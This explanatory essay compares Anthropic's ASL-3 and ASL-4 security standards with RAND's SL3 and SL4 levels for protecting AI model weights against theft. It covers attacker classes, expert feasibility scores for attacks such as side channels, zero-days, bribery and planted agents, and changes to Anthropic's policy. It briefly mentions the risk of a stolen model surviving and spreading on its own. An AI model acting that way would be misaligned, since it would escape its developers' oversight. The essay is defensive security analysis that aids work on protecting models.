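# How Anthropic's ASL-3 and ASL-4 security standards correspond to RAND's security levels SL3 and SL4

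## What the two scales grade and what it would mean for them to match

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are grades of protection that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applies to its own AI. Anthropic (2023) introduced them in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public framework for managing catastrophic risks. The American nonprofit RAND set out its security levels, numbered SL1 to SL5, in the May 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). They grade how well a computer system resists attempts to steal an AI model from it.

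Whether ASL-3 corresponds to SL3, and ASL-4 to SL4, depends first on what each scale grades. The correspondence seems natural because level 3 on both scales concerns criminal hackers, among others, and level 4 concerns states. If it holds, a company with ASL-3 protection has reached RAND's SL3.

### Model weights and what a thief can do with them

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called weights, which store what the model learned as training adjusted them to improve its performance. The expensive parts of building a model, namely the training data, algorithmic improvements and computing time, all go into producing this file. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those expenses and needs only two more things: hardware to run the model and the model's architecture, which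 is the structure the numbers fit into. In 2024, RAND put the hardware cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

The weights are also the easiest part to defend, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture. Frontier models take up terabytes, so an attempt to copy one out is at least noticeable, and most staff can work through an interface without reading the whole file. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

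Theft matters more than ordinary misuse because a company controls a model mostly through safeguards outside the weights. When customers use Claude over the internet, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, so Anthropic can screen requests, keep logs, close accounts and fix a weakness the day after someone finds it. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of these safeguards. The stolen model would still have its refusal training, which is part of the weights, but Anthropic judged in 2023 that a thief could "almost certainly" remove it with further training, at under 1% of the original training cost. It therefore decided to classify a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not the finished product would refuse to use them.

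How much harm a theft could cause depends on the model. In 2023 Anthropic did not believe that merely possessing the models of the day posed a significant risk of catastrophe, by which it meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It expected a stolen model at the next level, ASL-3, to carry a significant risk of catastrophe through weapons and a small risk that the model could survive and spread by itself. RAND's report likewise excludes models whose weights don't need protection, including any that the developer has already released to the public.

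### Anthropic's levels and what triggers them

Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous pathogens. In the 2023 version, ASL-1 covered models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and its contemporaries. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. It also pointed out that the biosafety analogy fails at the higher levels, because the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens.

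"ASL-3" originally had two meanings. Anthropic explained in a footnote that an ASL was primarily a set of safety measures, but that people could also speak of "an ASL-3 model" if its capabilities merited those measures. In version 2.0 (October 2024), the company dropped the second meaning. An ASL was then only a group of safeguards, and a separate concept, the capability threshold, determined when a model needed them.

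Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the standards a model needed depended on which capability thresholds it reached. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by people with access to the model, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which guards against theft of the weights. A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard. For such a model, Anthropic also had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

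Only the security half of an ASL can correspond to a RAND security level, because RAND's study excludes the misuse of legitimate access. A claim that "ASL-3 is SL3" can therefore apply only to the ASL-3 Security Standard.

Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe protections for models that already exist. It found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities, and it never fully specified the ASL-4 Security Standard. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on December 2.

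### How RAND's researchers built their levels

Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley of RAND wrote the report with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. They wrote it because several AI companies had published policies that tied a model's capabilities to safety requirements, but outsiders had no common way to tell how secure a company's measures actually made it. They wanted to help security teams plan and to give policymakers a basis for discussion.

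*Securing AI Model Weights* draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Six were government national security staff, six were prominent people in the information security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. The other 18 had all worked in frontier AI: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at the leading companies, and four independent experts who had previously worked at such organisations. The benchmarks therefore reflect what people in the industry thought feasible and necessary, which makes them more realistic but perhaps less independent. The paper also warns that the experts sometimes disagreed sharply and that not all of them backed every recommendation.

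The construction went in four steps:

1. The authors sorted attack operations into five classes by the resources and capabilities behind them, which they called operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.
2. They listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins.
3. With the experts, they scored how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5.
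4. They placed each protective measure in the lowest security level at which the corresponding attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it guards against, then revised the lists with the experts so that the defences would overlap.

A system at SL3 can thus likely thwart OC3 operations, and so on up the scale. Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that the report estimates to be the minimum for reaching it. Lahav's company, Irregular, describes the benchmarks as preliminary in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its short page on the report, and says they "roughly achieve" each level.

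The inputs to these four steps are attackers, attacks and defences, not the model's capabilities. RAND's report called the assessment of a model's danger to society "a nascent field" and suggested only that developers might in future choose their security measures according to each model's assessed risk. An SL therefore describes how well a system resists theft, not which models need that resistance. An ASL is a company's own standard, and a model's capabilities determine whether it is required.

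### A common origin

Still, the two scales influenced each other. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to ASL-3 security measures developed in consultation with the researchers writing a forthcoming RAND report. An appendix listing the main ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures named Nevo and Lahav and was, by Anthropic's account, based on their draft. The RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites Anthropic's policy and says that its levels "align with existing voluntary policies". The experts it thanks include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief. It also thanks Paul Christiano, whose work on responsible scaling policies Anthropic had credited as a model for its own.

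The two scales are most clearly similar at level 2. Anthropic's ASL-2 list of 2023 and RAND's SL2 benchmark of 2024 both include reviews of suppliers' security, visitor logs, hardware security keys, regular compulsory training, procedures for lost devices, and bounties for people who report flaws. The definitions are also so similar that coincidence is very unlikely. By 2025 Anthropic was defining the ASL-2 Security Standard as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", and RAND's definition of SL2 uses the phrase "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts".

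Although the two scales have a common origin, their numbers don't match at the lower levels. ASL-1 required no security measures because ASL-1 models are harmless, while SL1 includes multifactor authentication, access logs, encryption and other measures because keeping out even amateur hackers takes some effort. RAND left insiders (people with legitimate access who steal or help to steal) out of its threat model for SL2 and first included an insider threat programme in its benchmark for SL3, whereas Anthropic promised one at ASL-2.

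RAND's remark about aligning with existing policies doesn't settle the matter either. RAND doesn't name a company there or match its levels to anyone else's. The remark comes just after the observation that companies often define their levels by the attackers to be stopped, so it most likely means that RAND's scale is built in the same way. RAND added that the companies' frameworks had "not yet defined concrete plans for security measures" and offered its own levels as "a rough blueprint", which a company may or may not follow.

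Anthropic drew only partly on the RAND report. In version 2.0, five months after RAND published, the company replaced its detailed ASL-3 list with broader requirements about outcomes. Version 2.2 cited the report as one of several pieces of guidance to follow "where appropriate", alongside advice from American and allied government agencies and several general security standards. In 2026, Anthropic recommended that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for certain very capable models. Although "roughly" allows some deviation from SL4, the recommendation suggests that Anthropic would have named SL3 if it had meant ASL-3 to match it.

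### Three tests of a match

Two security levels may correspond in one sense but not in another, so it helps to ask separately about the attackers each level is meant to stop, the measures and proof it calls for, and its place in a policy.

Two levels match on attackers if they aim to stop the same people with about the same confidence. RAND defined each level by a class of operations that the system will "likely thwart". Anthropic listed the groups that its ASL-3 Security Standard did and did not cover. Comparing the two means checking whether either includes attackers that the other leaves out, and judging how much protection is meant by "likely thwart" and Anthropic's "highly protected", since neither is given a number.

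The two scales could address the same attackers and still differ in the measures they require and the evidence they accept. RAND listed concrete measures but provided no procedure for certifying anyone, and it described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report arguing that the company's measures satisfied the standard, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic's claim to meet ASL-3 therefore records a decision by two executives, whereas a claim that a system is at SL3 is a judgement about how it would fare under attack, which anyone with enough evidence could dispute.

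**Place in a policy.** This test concerns what triggers a level and whether the level then binds anyone. RAND's levels have no triggers and bind nobody until somebody writes them into a rule. Anthropic's levels have always had triggers, but how strictly they bind the company has changed. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Its 2025 policy still required it to restrict models that lacked the required protection and, in the extreme case, to delete their weights, but a footnote allowed it to lower the requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now calls the policy voluntary and separates its own plans from its advice to the whole industry. The research organisation GovAI noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that RAND's SL4 had become part of the industry advice rather than Anthropic's own plans,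 and that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, though without lowering any protection already in place.

The difference began to matter in practice in November 2026, when Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security across the industry for that threshold. Its own plan lists research projects on defence against the world's best-resourced attackers but sets no date for reaching SL4. Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations itself only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

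## The attackers behind RAND's SL3 and SL4

Each of RAND's security levels describes a system that can resist a particular class of attack, so a comparison of ASL-3 with SL3 has to start with the attackers RAND had in mind. It is only roughly right to say, as people usually do, that SL3 is for criminals and SL4 is for states.

### Five classes of operation

An operation belongs to one of RAND's five classes of operational capacity if it is weaker than, or roughly comparable to, the operation listed for that class in the table.

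| Class and title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
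| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access. Insiders have far less money and skill but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
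| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, plus state resources as in OC4 |

RAND specified that each class's definition overrides its illustrative title, so the name of the attacker doesn't settle the class. World-famous criminal hackers usually belong in OC3, but a low-priority attack that a capable group launches against many targets is only OC2. A small intelligence agency that gave ten people a few months and $1 million, without much help from the rest of the state, could fall in OC3, although OC3's title mentions only criminals and insiders. RAND also put well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies in OC3.

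Each class includes the capacities of all those below it, so a system that can resist OC4 must also resist the syndicates and insiders of OC3.

RAND then defined one security level for each class:

- SL1: a system that can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2: a system that can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, in which the attacker makes a moderate effort or has no particular target (OC2).
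- SL3: a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4: a system that can likely thwart most of the standard operations that leading cyber-capable institutions carry out (OC4).
- SL5: a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations to which the very best of those institutions give top priority (OC5).

The attacker's budget grows only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, compared with a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The larger change is in resources that criminals can't easily buy, such as legal cover, access to communications networks, and colleagues whose job is to recruit informants or enter buildings.

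The $10 million budget for an OC4 operation also covers only the operation itself, not the tools that earlier budgets paid for. RAND warned that price estimates can mislead when the attacker is a state. An analyst might estimate that a method of remotely taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

### From an attack to a security level

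The classes by themselves don't tell a company what to protect. For that, RAND used its list of 38 attacks, which fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
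- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists an attack if RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also includes attacks that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

The experts scored feasibility on RAND's scale, where 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. Each score is for one operation against one arbitrary target, which RAND took to be an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. If an attack consists of defeating a particular defence, the experts assumed that the target had that defence.

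RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly brought the attacker closer to stealing the model weights, even if the attacker still needed other attacks to get them. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. The estimate also had to account for the attacker's willingness to accept the costs and risks.

Side-channel attacks show how a score becomes a requirement. In these attacks, a thief recovers secrets from the physical by-products of computing, such as a machine's electromagnetic signals or sounds. The experts scored this attack 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. RAND counted any score above 1 as feasible and placed each measure at the lowest level that needs it, so it put side-channel defences in SL4.

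The SL3 benchmark has no measures aimed specifically at side channels. The SL4 benchmark adds simple precautions against them. Machines that hold weights should not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. At SL5, RAND added more advanced protection, such as injecting noise and delaying operations to disguise their timing.

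Other attacks enter the scale at different points, as this selection from RAND's scores shows:

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level at which RAND's rule calls for defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
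| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

The scores are less exact than they look. RAND described them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers and most commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND threw out opinions that documented attacks contradicted. It also didn't apply the placement rule mechanically, partly because some measures interact.

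The cut-off is somewhat questionable because RAND called attacks with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", even though that score covers any chance of success up to one in five. An attack near the top of that range would be a real threat, especially if the attacker could try it more than once. A low score therefore doesn't show that an attack is impossible for that class of attacker, though in practice a defence against something else may also block the attack, and it would usually be only one step in a theft.

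### What a state operation adds

RAND counted eight attacks that are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. However, nine rows of its scores fit that description. Eight of these attacks become feasible at OC4, and the ninth, military takeover, only at OC5. RAND also says elsewhere in the report that "about a dozen" attacks are beyond non-state actors, so the count is best treated as approximate.

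Besides side-channel attacks, the other seven that first become feasible at OC4 are:

- planting deliberate flaws in the algorithms or products that control access
- reconstructing the weights from the model's responses
- evading physical access controls
- breaking through the physical protection of hardware
- an armed break-in
- training an agent and getting them hired by the target
- gaining leverage over the whole organisation, for example through an investment that looks innocent at first

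Most of these methods depend on agents, patience, physical force or influence over other institutions rather than ordinary hacking, and software alone does little to stop them. RAND pointed out that a state doesn't need to train an agent for a particular AI company. Many employers look for similar people, so an intelligence agency can use someone it prepared years before it chose the target. One of RAND's examples is Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who passed information on weapons research to the Soviet Union.

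The remaining 29 attacks are already feasible for OC3, and 14 of them first score above 1 at OC3, more than at any other class. A company that moves from SL2 to SL3 thus faces more new kinds of attack than one that moves from SL3 to SL4. However, a standard state operation (OC4) brings some new methods and also scores higher than OC3 on 16 of the 29.

The clearest example is the zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. RAND cited market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million each. An OC2 attacker's whole budget would buy only the cheapest, while an OC3 group could afford several at the lower end or find its own. That roughly fits the scores for individual zero-days, which are 2 for OC2 and 4 for OC3.

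States can collect zero-days in bulk. RAND noted that Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the company responsible, and it expected the Chinese government to have access to most zero-days reported from China before anyone fixed them. It argued that an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different problem from one with two. Monitoring software and a modest second line of defence may stop an attacker with two, but one with 50 can break the monitoring as well.

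RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each must be a layer that the AI company believes would hold even if all the others failed completely. Under RAND's approach, testers examine each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the system.

### Why criminals and insiders share a class

Unlike the other classes, OC3 contains two very different kinds of attacker. One is a criminal group that has skill, tools and months to spend but starts outside the company. The other is a disgruntled researcher who may know little about hacking but already has a valid account. RAND grouped them because robust defense against either would require about the same investment, though not quite the same purchases.

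Some measures help against both outside hackers and insiders. Limits on what staff can do with the model weights also limit an outsider who has taken over an employee's laptop, because the company's systems treat the intruder as the employee. Other measures help against only one of these threats. Background checks don't stop a hacking group in another country, and prompt software updates do little about a colleague who can already log in.

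To meet SL3, a company must therefore be able to stop both syndicates and insiders, even though the definition joins them with "or". A company with excellent protection against criminal hackers but no serious insider threat programme would fall short. This matters for the comparison with ASL-3, because Anthropic doesn't treat all insiders alike.

Grouping the hackers and employees together also affects the scores, because RAND recorded the score of whichever member of the class was best at each attack. The OC3 scores therefore combine the hackers' technical skill with the employees' access, and probably overstate what most real members of the class could do alone. However, hackers and employees can work together. The experts gave OC3 a 4 for both bribery and extortion, the same as OC4, which suggests they thought a criminal group was about as likely as a routine state operation to succeed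 in bribing or extorting an employee.

RAND graded operations, so a theft by the same employee could fall into different classes. An employee who steals weights out of resentment is an OC3 insider. If a foreign intelligence service recruits that employee as part of a year-long, $10 million effort, the operation is OC4 under RAND's definitions. The employee might not know that an intelligence service is involved. RAND noted that recruiters can pretend to be anyone and adapt their story to the person's beliefs. For example, they can tell someone who wants AI development to slow down that the theft would help slow it.

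### Standard and top-priority operations

SL4 and SL5 both concern the world's leading cyber powers, but they differ in how much one of those powers cares about a particular target. According to RAND's definitions, the top nations can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, while top-priority operations are the "handful" that the most capable states care about most. The same agency could run an OC4 operation against an AI company one year and an OC5 operation the next if its government decided it had to have the weights.

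RAND collected figures on the scale of state hacking. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the Washington Post reported on. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and the FBI director implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

A hundred operations at the upper limit of OC4 would take 10,000 people and $1 billion a year, which is within a major power's means. A single operation at the upper limit of OC5 would cost $1 billion, more than the $400 million to $800 million that North Korea allegedly spent on its entire cyber effort in a year. Even a rich state could afford only a few OC5 operations of that size at once.

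A defender can't easily know in advance which kind of operation to expect, because the attacker decides and may change its mind as the model becomes more valuable. A company could reach SL4 and still lose its weights to a government that made the theft a national priority. A promise to protect a model "against states" could therefore mean SL4 or SL5 unless it also specifies how hard the state is trying. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

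### What "likely thwart" promises

The percentages behind RAND's scores measure single steps against a company with SL1 protection. The definition of SL3 concerns a whole operation against a much better-defended system, so the percentages don't put a number on the word "likely" in that definition. The definition of SL4 adds a second qualification, which is that the system will likely thwart "most" standard operations, so some could be expected to succeed even against a company that reaches SL4.

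The definition of SL5 is weaker still, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most of the operations in question. RAND's wording becomes more cautious as the attackers become stronger, so the levels shouldn't be read as offering equal confidence against different attackers.

Repeated attempts make the difference larger. In explaining its scores, RAND noted that if many operations of a class are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance that any given one does. The same reasoning applies to a complete theft. If a system stops each operation with probability *p*, and *n* operations succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

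If *p*, the chance of stopping a single operation, is 95%, which most people would call "likely", attackers have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five operations and a 64% chance in 20. Even if *p* is 99%, they have an 18% chance in 20 operations. These values of *p* are illustrative, and real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises the risk, but a defence that stopped one group may well stop another that uses the same method.

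More than one capable state may want the weights of a leading model, and only one attempt to steal them has to succeed. A system could therefore meet the definition of SL4 against each attempt and still lose its weights over several years. SL4 describes how well a system resists a single operation, so a company that wants to know its total risk also has to estimate how many operations it will face.

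### How firm the scale is

RAND's experts agreed much more about the security needed against weaker attackers than against stronger ones. They largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. Some wanted the SL3 benchmark slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would already keep out every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL3 is therefore a fairly stable reference point for a comparison with ASL-3, but SL4 is less stable because experts who accept its definition can still disagree widely about what a company needs to reach it.

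How much the experts disagreed also depended on the kind of attack. Their opinions varied little about ordinary hacking but a great deal about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence, which account for much of the difference between OC3 and OC4. Most of the experts agreed that nobody could be very sure about attacks specific to AI.

RAND gave several reasons its scores might be too low. Intelligence agencies probably know of methods that outside experts don't. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate from known cases would miss much of what states do. Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A company would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government if that government were prepared to use its powers against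 the company.

The scores also reflect conditions in 2024. RAND noted that the nature of social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks could change very quickly. If such an attack becomes easier, a class that once scored 1 may score 2 or more, and the defence against it would belong in a lower security level. A company that implemented the 2024 measures for SL3 might therefore no longer be able to thwart OC3.

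*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) reproduces RAND's five attacker classes and five security levels unchanged and applies them to the theft of ideas, such as new training techniques. An idea can leak in a short conversation, and experts consulted for the paper judged several ways of stealing one, for example through former employees, feasible even for OC1. The difficulty of a theft therefore depends on what the attacker is trying to steal as well as on the attacker's resources.

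Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and called the new ones ISL1 to ISL5, for insights, with "SL" covering both. They suggested that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 and only ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target its weights. A company that claims "SL4" without further explanation could now mean WSL4 or ISL4, although the 2024 report's SL3 and SL4 correspond to WSL3 and WSL4.

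## Outside attackers under ASL-3: criminals, rival companies and states

RAND sorted attacks by the people, time and money behind them, while Anthropic sorted them mostly by who the attacker is. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal model weights. The outsiders it listed among these attackers were hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, non-targeted techniques.

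Anthropic excluded two kinds of outside attacker from the scope of the ASL-3 standard: any state-sponsored programme that specifically targets the company, and about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attack chains (new sequences of linked exploits) that use zero-days. The policy doesn't name these actors.

RAND's categories are different, so the last two columns of this table apply its definitions to the operations each group would typically run.

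| Outside attackers | ASL-3 (versions 2.0 to 2.2) | Likely RAND class | Does SL3 cover them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | In scope | OC1 or OC2 for one person, OC3 for a skilled team | Yes |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | In scope | OC3, or OC2 for low-effort attacks on many targets | Yes, up to OC3's limits |
| Terrorist organisations | In scope | OC3 if well resourced | Yes |
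| Corporate espionage teams | In scope | OC3 | Yes, up to OC3's limits |
| State programmes using broad, non-targeted techniques | In scope | Usually OC2 | Yes |
| State programmes targeting Anthropic | Out of scope | Usually OC4 or OC5, OC3 if small | Only the small ones |
| About ten non-state actors with state-level resources | Out of scope | Probably OC4 at full strength | Only their smaller operations |

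ASL-3 and RAND's OC3 category agree on most types of outside attacker. They differ on some because ASL-3 sets no limit on an attacker's budget or staff, whereas OC3 only covers operations by roughly ten professionals, lasting several months, with a budget of up to $1 million.

A rival company could easily exceed those limits, because a leading model might be worth far more than $1 million to a competitor. A $5 million operation to steal it would be too large for OC3, so SL3 would not cover it. Anthropic's list includes corporate espionage teams regardless of budget, so ASL-3 as written covers more corporate attackers than SL3 does.

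A minor intelligence agency's attempt to steal Claude's weights can fall within OC3, so a system at SL3 should probably stop it. But ASL-3 doesn't cover such an attempt, because the attacker is a state targeting Anthropic.

### What became of the promise about states

In version 1.0 of its policy, the first, Anthropic made a commitment that covered targeted attacks by states. It committed to security under which non-state attackers were unlikely to be able to steal the weights and advanced attackers such as states could not steal them "without significant expense". An appendix described the commitment on advanced attackers as "some defense against state-level attackers".

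Anthropic did not specify an amount for "significant expense". Whatever the amount, the promise was weaker than SL4, which requires a system that will likely thwart most standard state operations, not just make them costly. If a state had spent heavily and stolen the weights, that would have been consistent with ASL-3 as Anthropic first described it.

In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic replaced this wording with the two lists and dropped the phrase about expense. From then on, the standard didn't require Anthropic to make a targeted theft cost a state anything. A state will still have to spend some time and money getting past the defences against criminals, but only as a side effect.

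The 2024 policy kept part of the promise. It explicitly covered untargeted state campaigns, the easiest state attacks to stop, and aimed for being "highly protected" against them, which is stronger than making them expensive. It dropped the promise for other state attacks.

Anthropic described this change in the version 2.0 changelog as having "clarified" which actors were in and out of scope. In the same entry, it said explicitly that it had removed an ASL-2 commitment to protect against distillation attacks (training a copy of a model on its answers) and other attacks at scale. Someone who read only the changelog would learn that Anthropic had removed this commitment, but not that it had also dropped the ASL-3 promise about states.

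Anthropic repeated the lists of outside attackers word for word in version 2.1 in March 2025. In version 2.2 that May, it changed only a footnote about insiders and called this a minor revision.

Anthropic's summaries are less exact than the lists. A table in version 2.2 still lists the ASL-3 standards as protecting against "non-state adversaries", without mentioning the ten exceptions or the state campaigns that are in scope. In its May 2025 report on putting ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic described the excluded outsiders as nation-state attackers and actors at the level of an "advanced persistent threat" (APT), the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time. That summary gives no number, and the label could easily cover more than ten groups. The policy is binding, but the summary may better reflect what the security team had in mind when it chose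 its defences.

### The two borderline groups

ASL-3 covers some state-sponsored programmes, but this mostly doesn't extend it into SL4, the level for states. A state's untargeted campaign is usually only OC2 under RAND's definitions, so SL2 already addresses it.

Anthropic followed "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" with "i.e., not novel attack chains", as if the two were the same. They often coincide, because attackers tend to save new exploits for valuable targets. But a state could use a novel chain against thousands of companies at once, or send an ordinary phishing email to Anthropic alone. The policy doesn't make clear whether either attack is in scope. The phishing email is probably out of scope, because the policy excludes programmes that "specifically target us" and mentions novel chains only as an example of how they might do so.

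The exclusion of about ten non-state actors predates the lists. It first appeared in a footnote to version 1.0, where Anthropic defined "non-state attackers" as hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, except for the roughly ten with state-level resources or backing. The footnote was meant to clarify whose misuse of a model the ASL-3 capability threshold covered, but the security commitment used the same term and so excluded the ten as well. In 2023 they presumably still counted among the "advanced threat actors" who would face significant expense, but after version 2.0 they no longer did.

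This exclusion applies only to groups that can use zero-days and also have state-level resources or backing, so a skilled gang with an ordinary budget is still in scope. RAND scored OC3 attackers 4 out of 5 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days, so ASL-3 would have fallen well short of SL3 if it had excluded everyone who could do this.

A group with state-level resources would probably be running OC4 operations at full strength, which SL3 isn't meant to stop either. RAND wrote that OC3 includes the operations of "many" world-renowned criminal hacker groups, so a few may exceed it. The main difference is that Anthropic excluded certain actors whatever they do, while RAND would look at the operation. If one of the ten groups Anthropic excluded had five people spend a month trying to steal the weights, SL3 would cover the attempt and ASL-3 would not.

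### Whether a thief would keep the weights

Anthropic left out both groups because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This makes sense for weapons, because a model that can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon is much less help to a government that already employs weapons scientists.

It was also partly testable. Before relying on ASL-3, Anthropic had to check that the model was well below the next weapons threshold, the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. If a model might have passed that threshold, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4.

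But the test assumes that only the thief will use the stolen model. A thief can also sell the weights, give them to an ally or lose them. Anthropic justified the ASL-3 weapons threshold by arguing that the capability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage. Those people are just as dangerous if they get the weights from a foreign intelligence agency that stole them. In 2023 Anthropic warned of a stolen model in the hands of a "malicious or careless actor".

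Even an intelligence agency capable of stealing model weights could be careless and lose control of them. RAND listed several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. It cited press reports on secrets lost by the National Security Agency and on CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained.

However, a state has good reasons to keep stolen weights to itself. The weights are worth less once everyone has them, publication could expose the theft, and no government wants its enemies to have help with biological weapons. Deliberate release by a state therefore seems fairly unlikely, and accidental loss is the bigger worry. These reasons are weaker for the ten non-state actors, some of whom may sell what they steal for a living. Anthropic gave the same reason for both exclusions, but it is more convincing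 for states.

The reason is also weaker for harms other than weapons. Version 2.2 accepted ASL-3 security for a model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher, and a state with its own AI programme might gain a good deal by stealing such a model. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected its threshold for automated AI research to require protection against states, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". It then split the threshold in two and kept that expectation only for the higher one.

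Up to version 2.2, the policy had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic promised only to keep assessing whether its models could significantly enhance sophisticated attacks, so no fixed test could show that a model added little to a state's hacking. In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described hacking operations from the previous six months in which attackers, including suspected state-sponsored groups, had used Claude. These groups evidently thought Claude was worth using, but the report doesn't establish how much Claude helped them, and the models were newer than those Anthropic had in mind in 2025.

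### Three attacks under both scales

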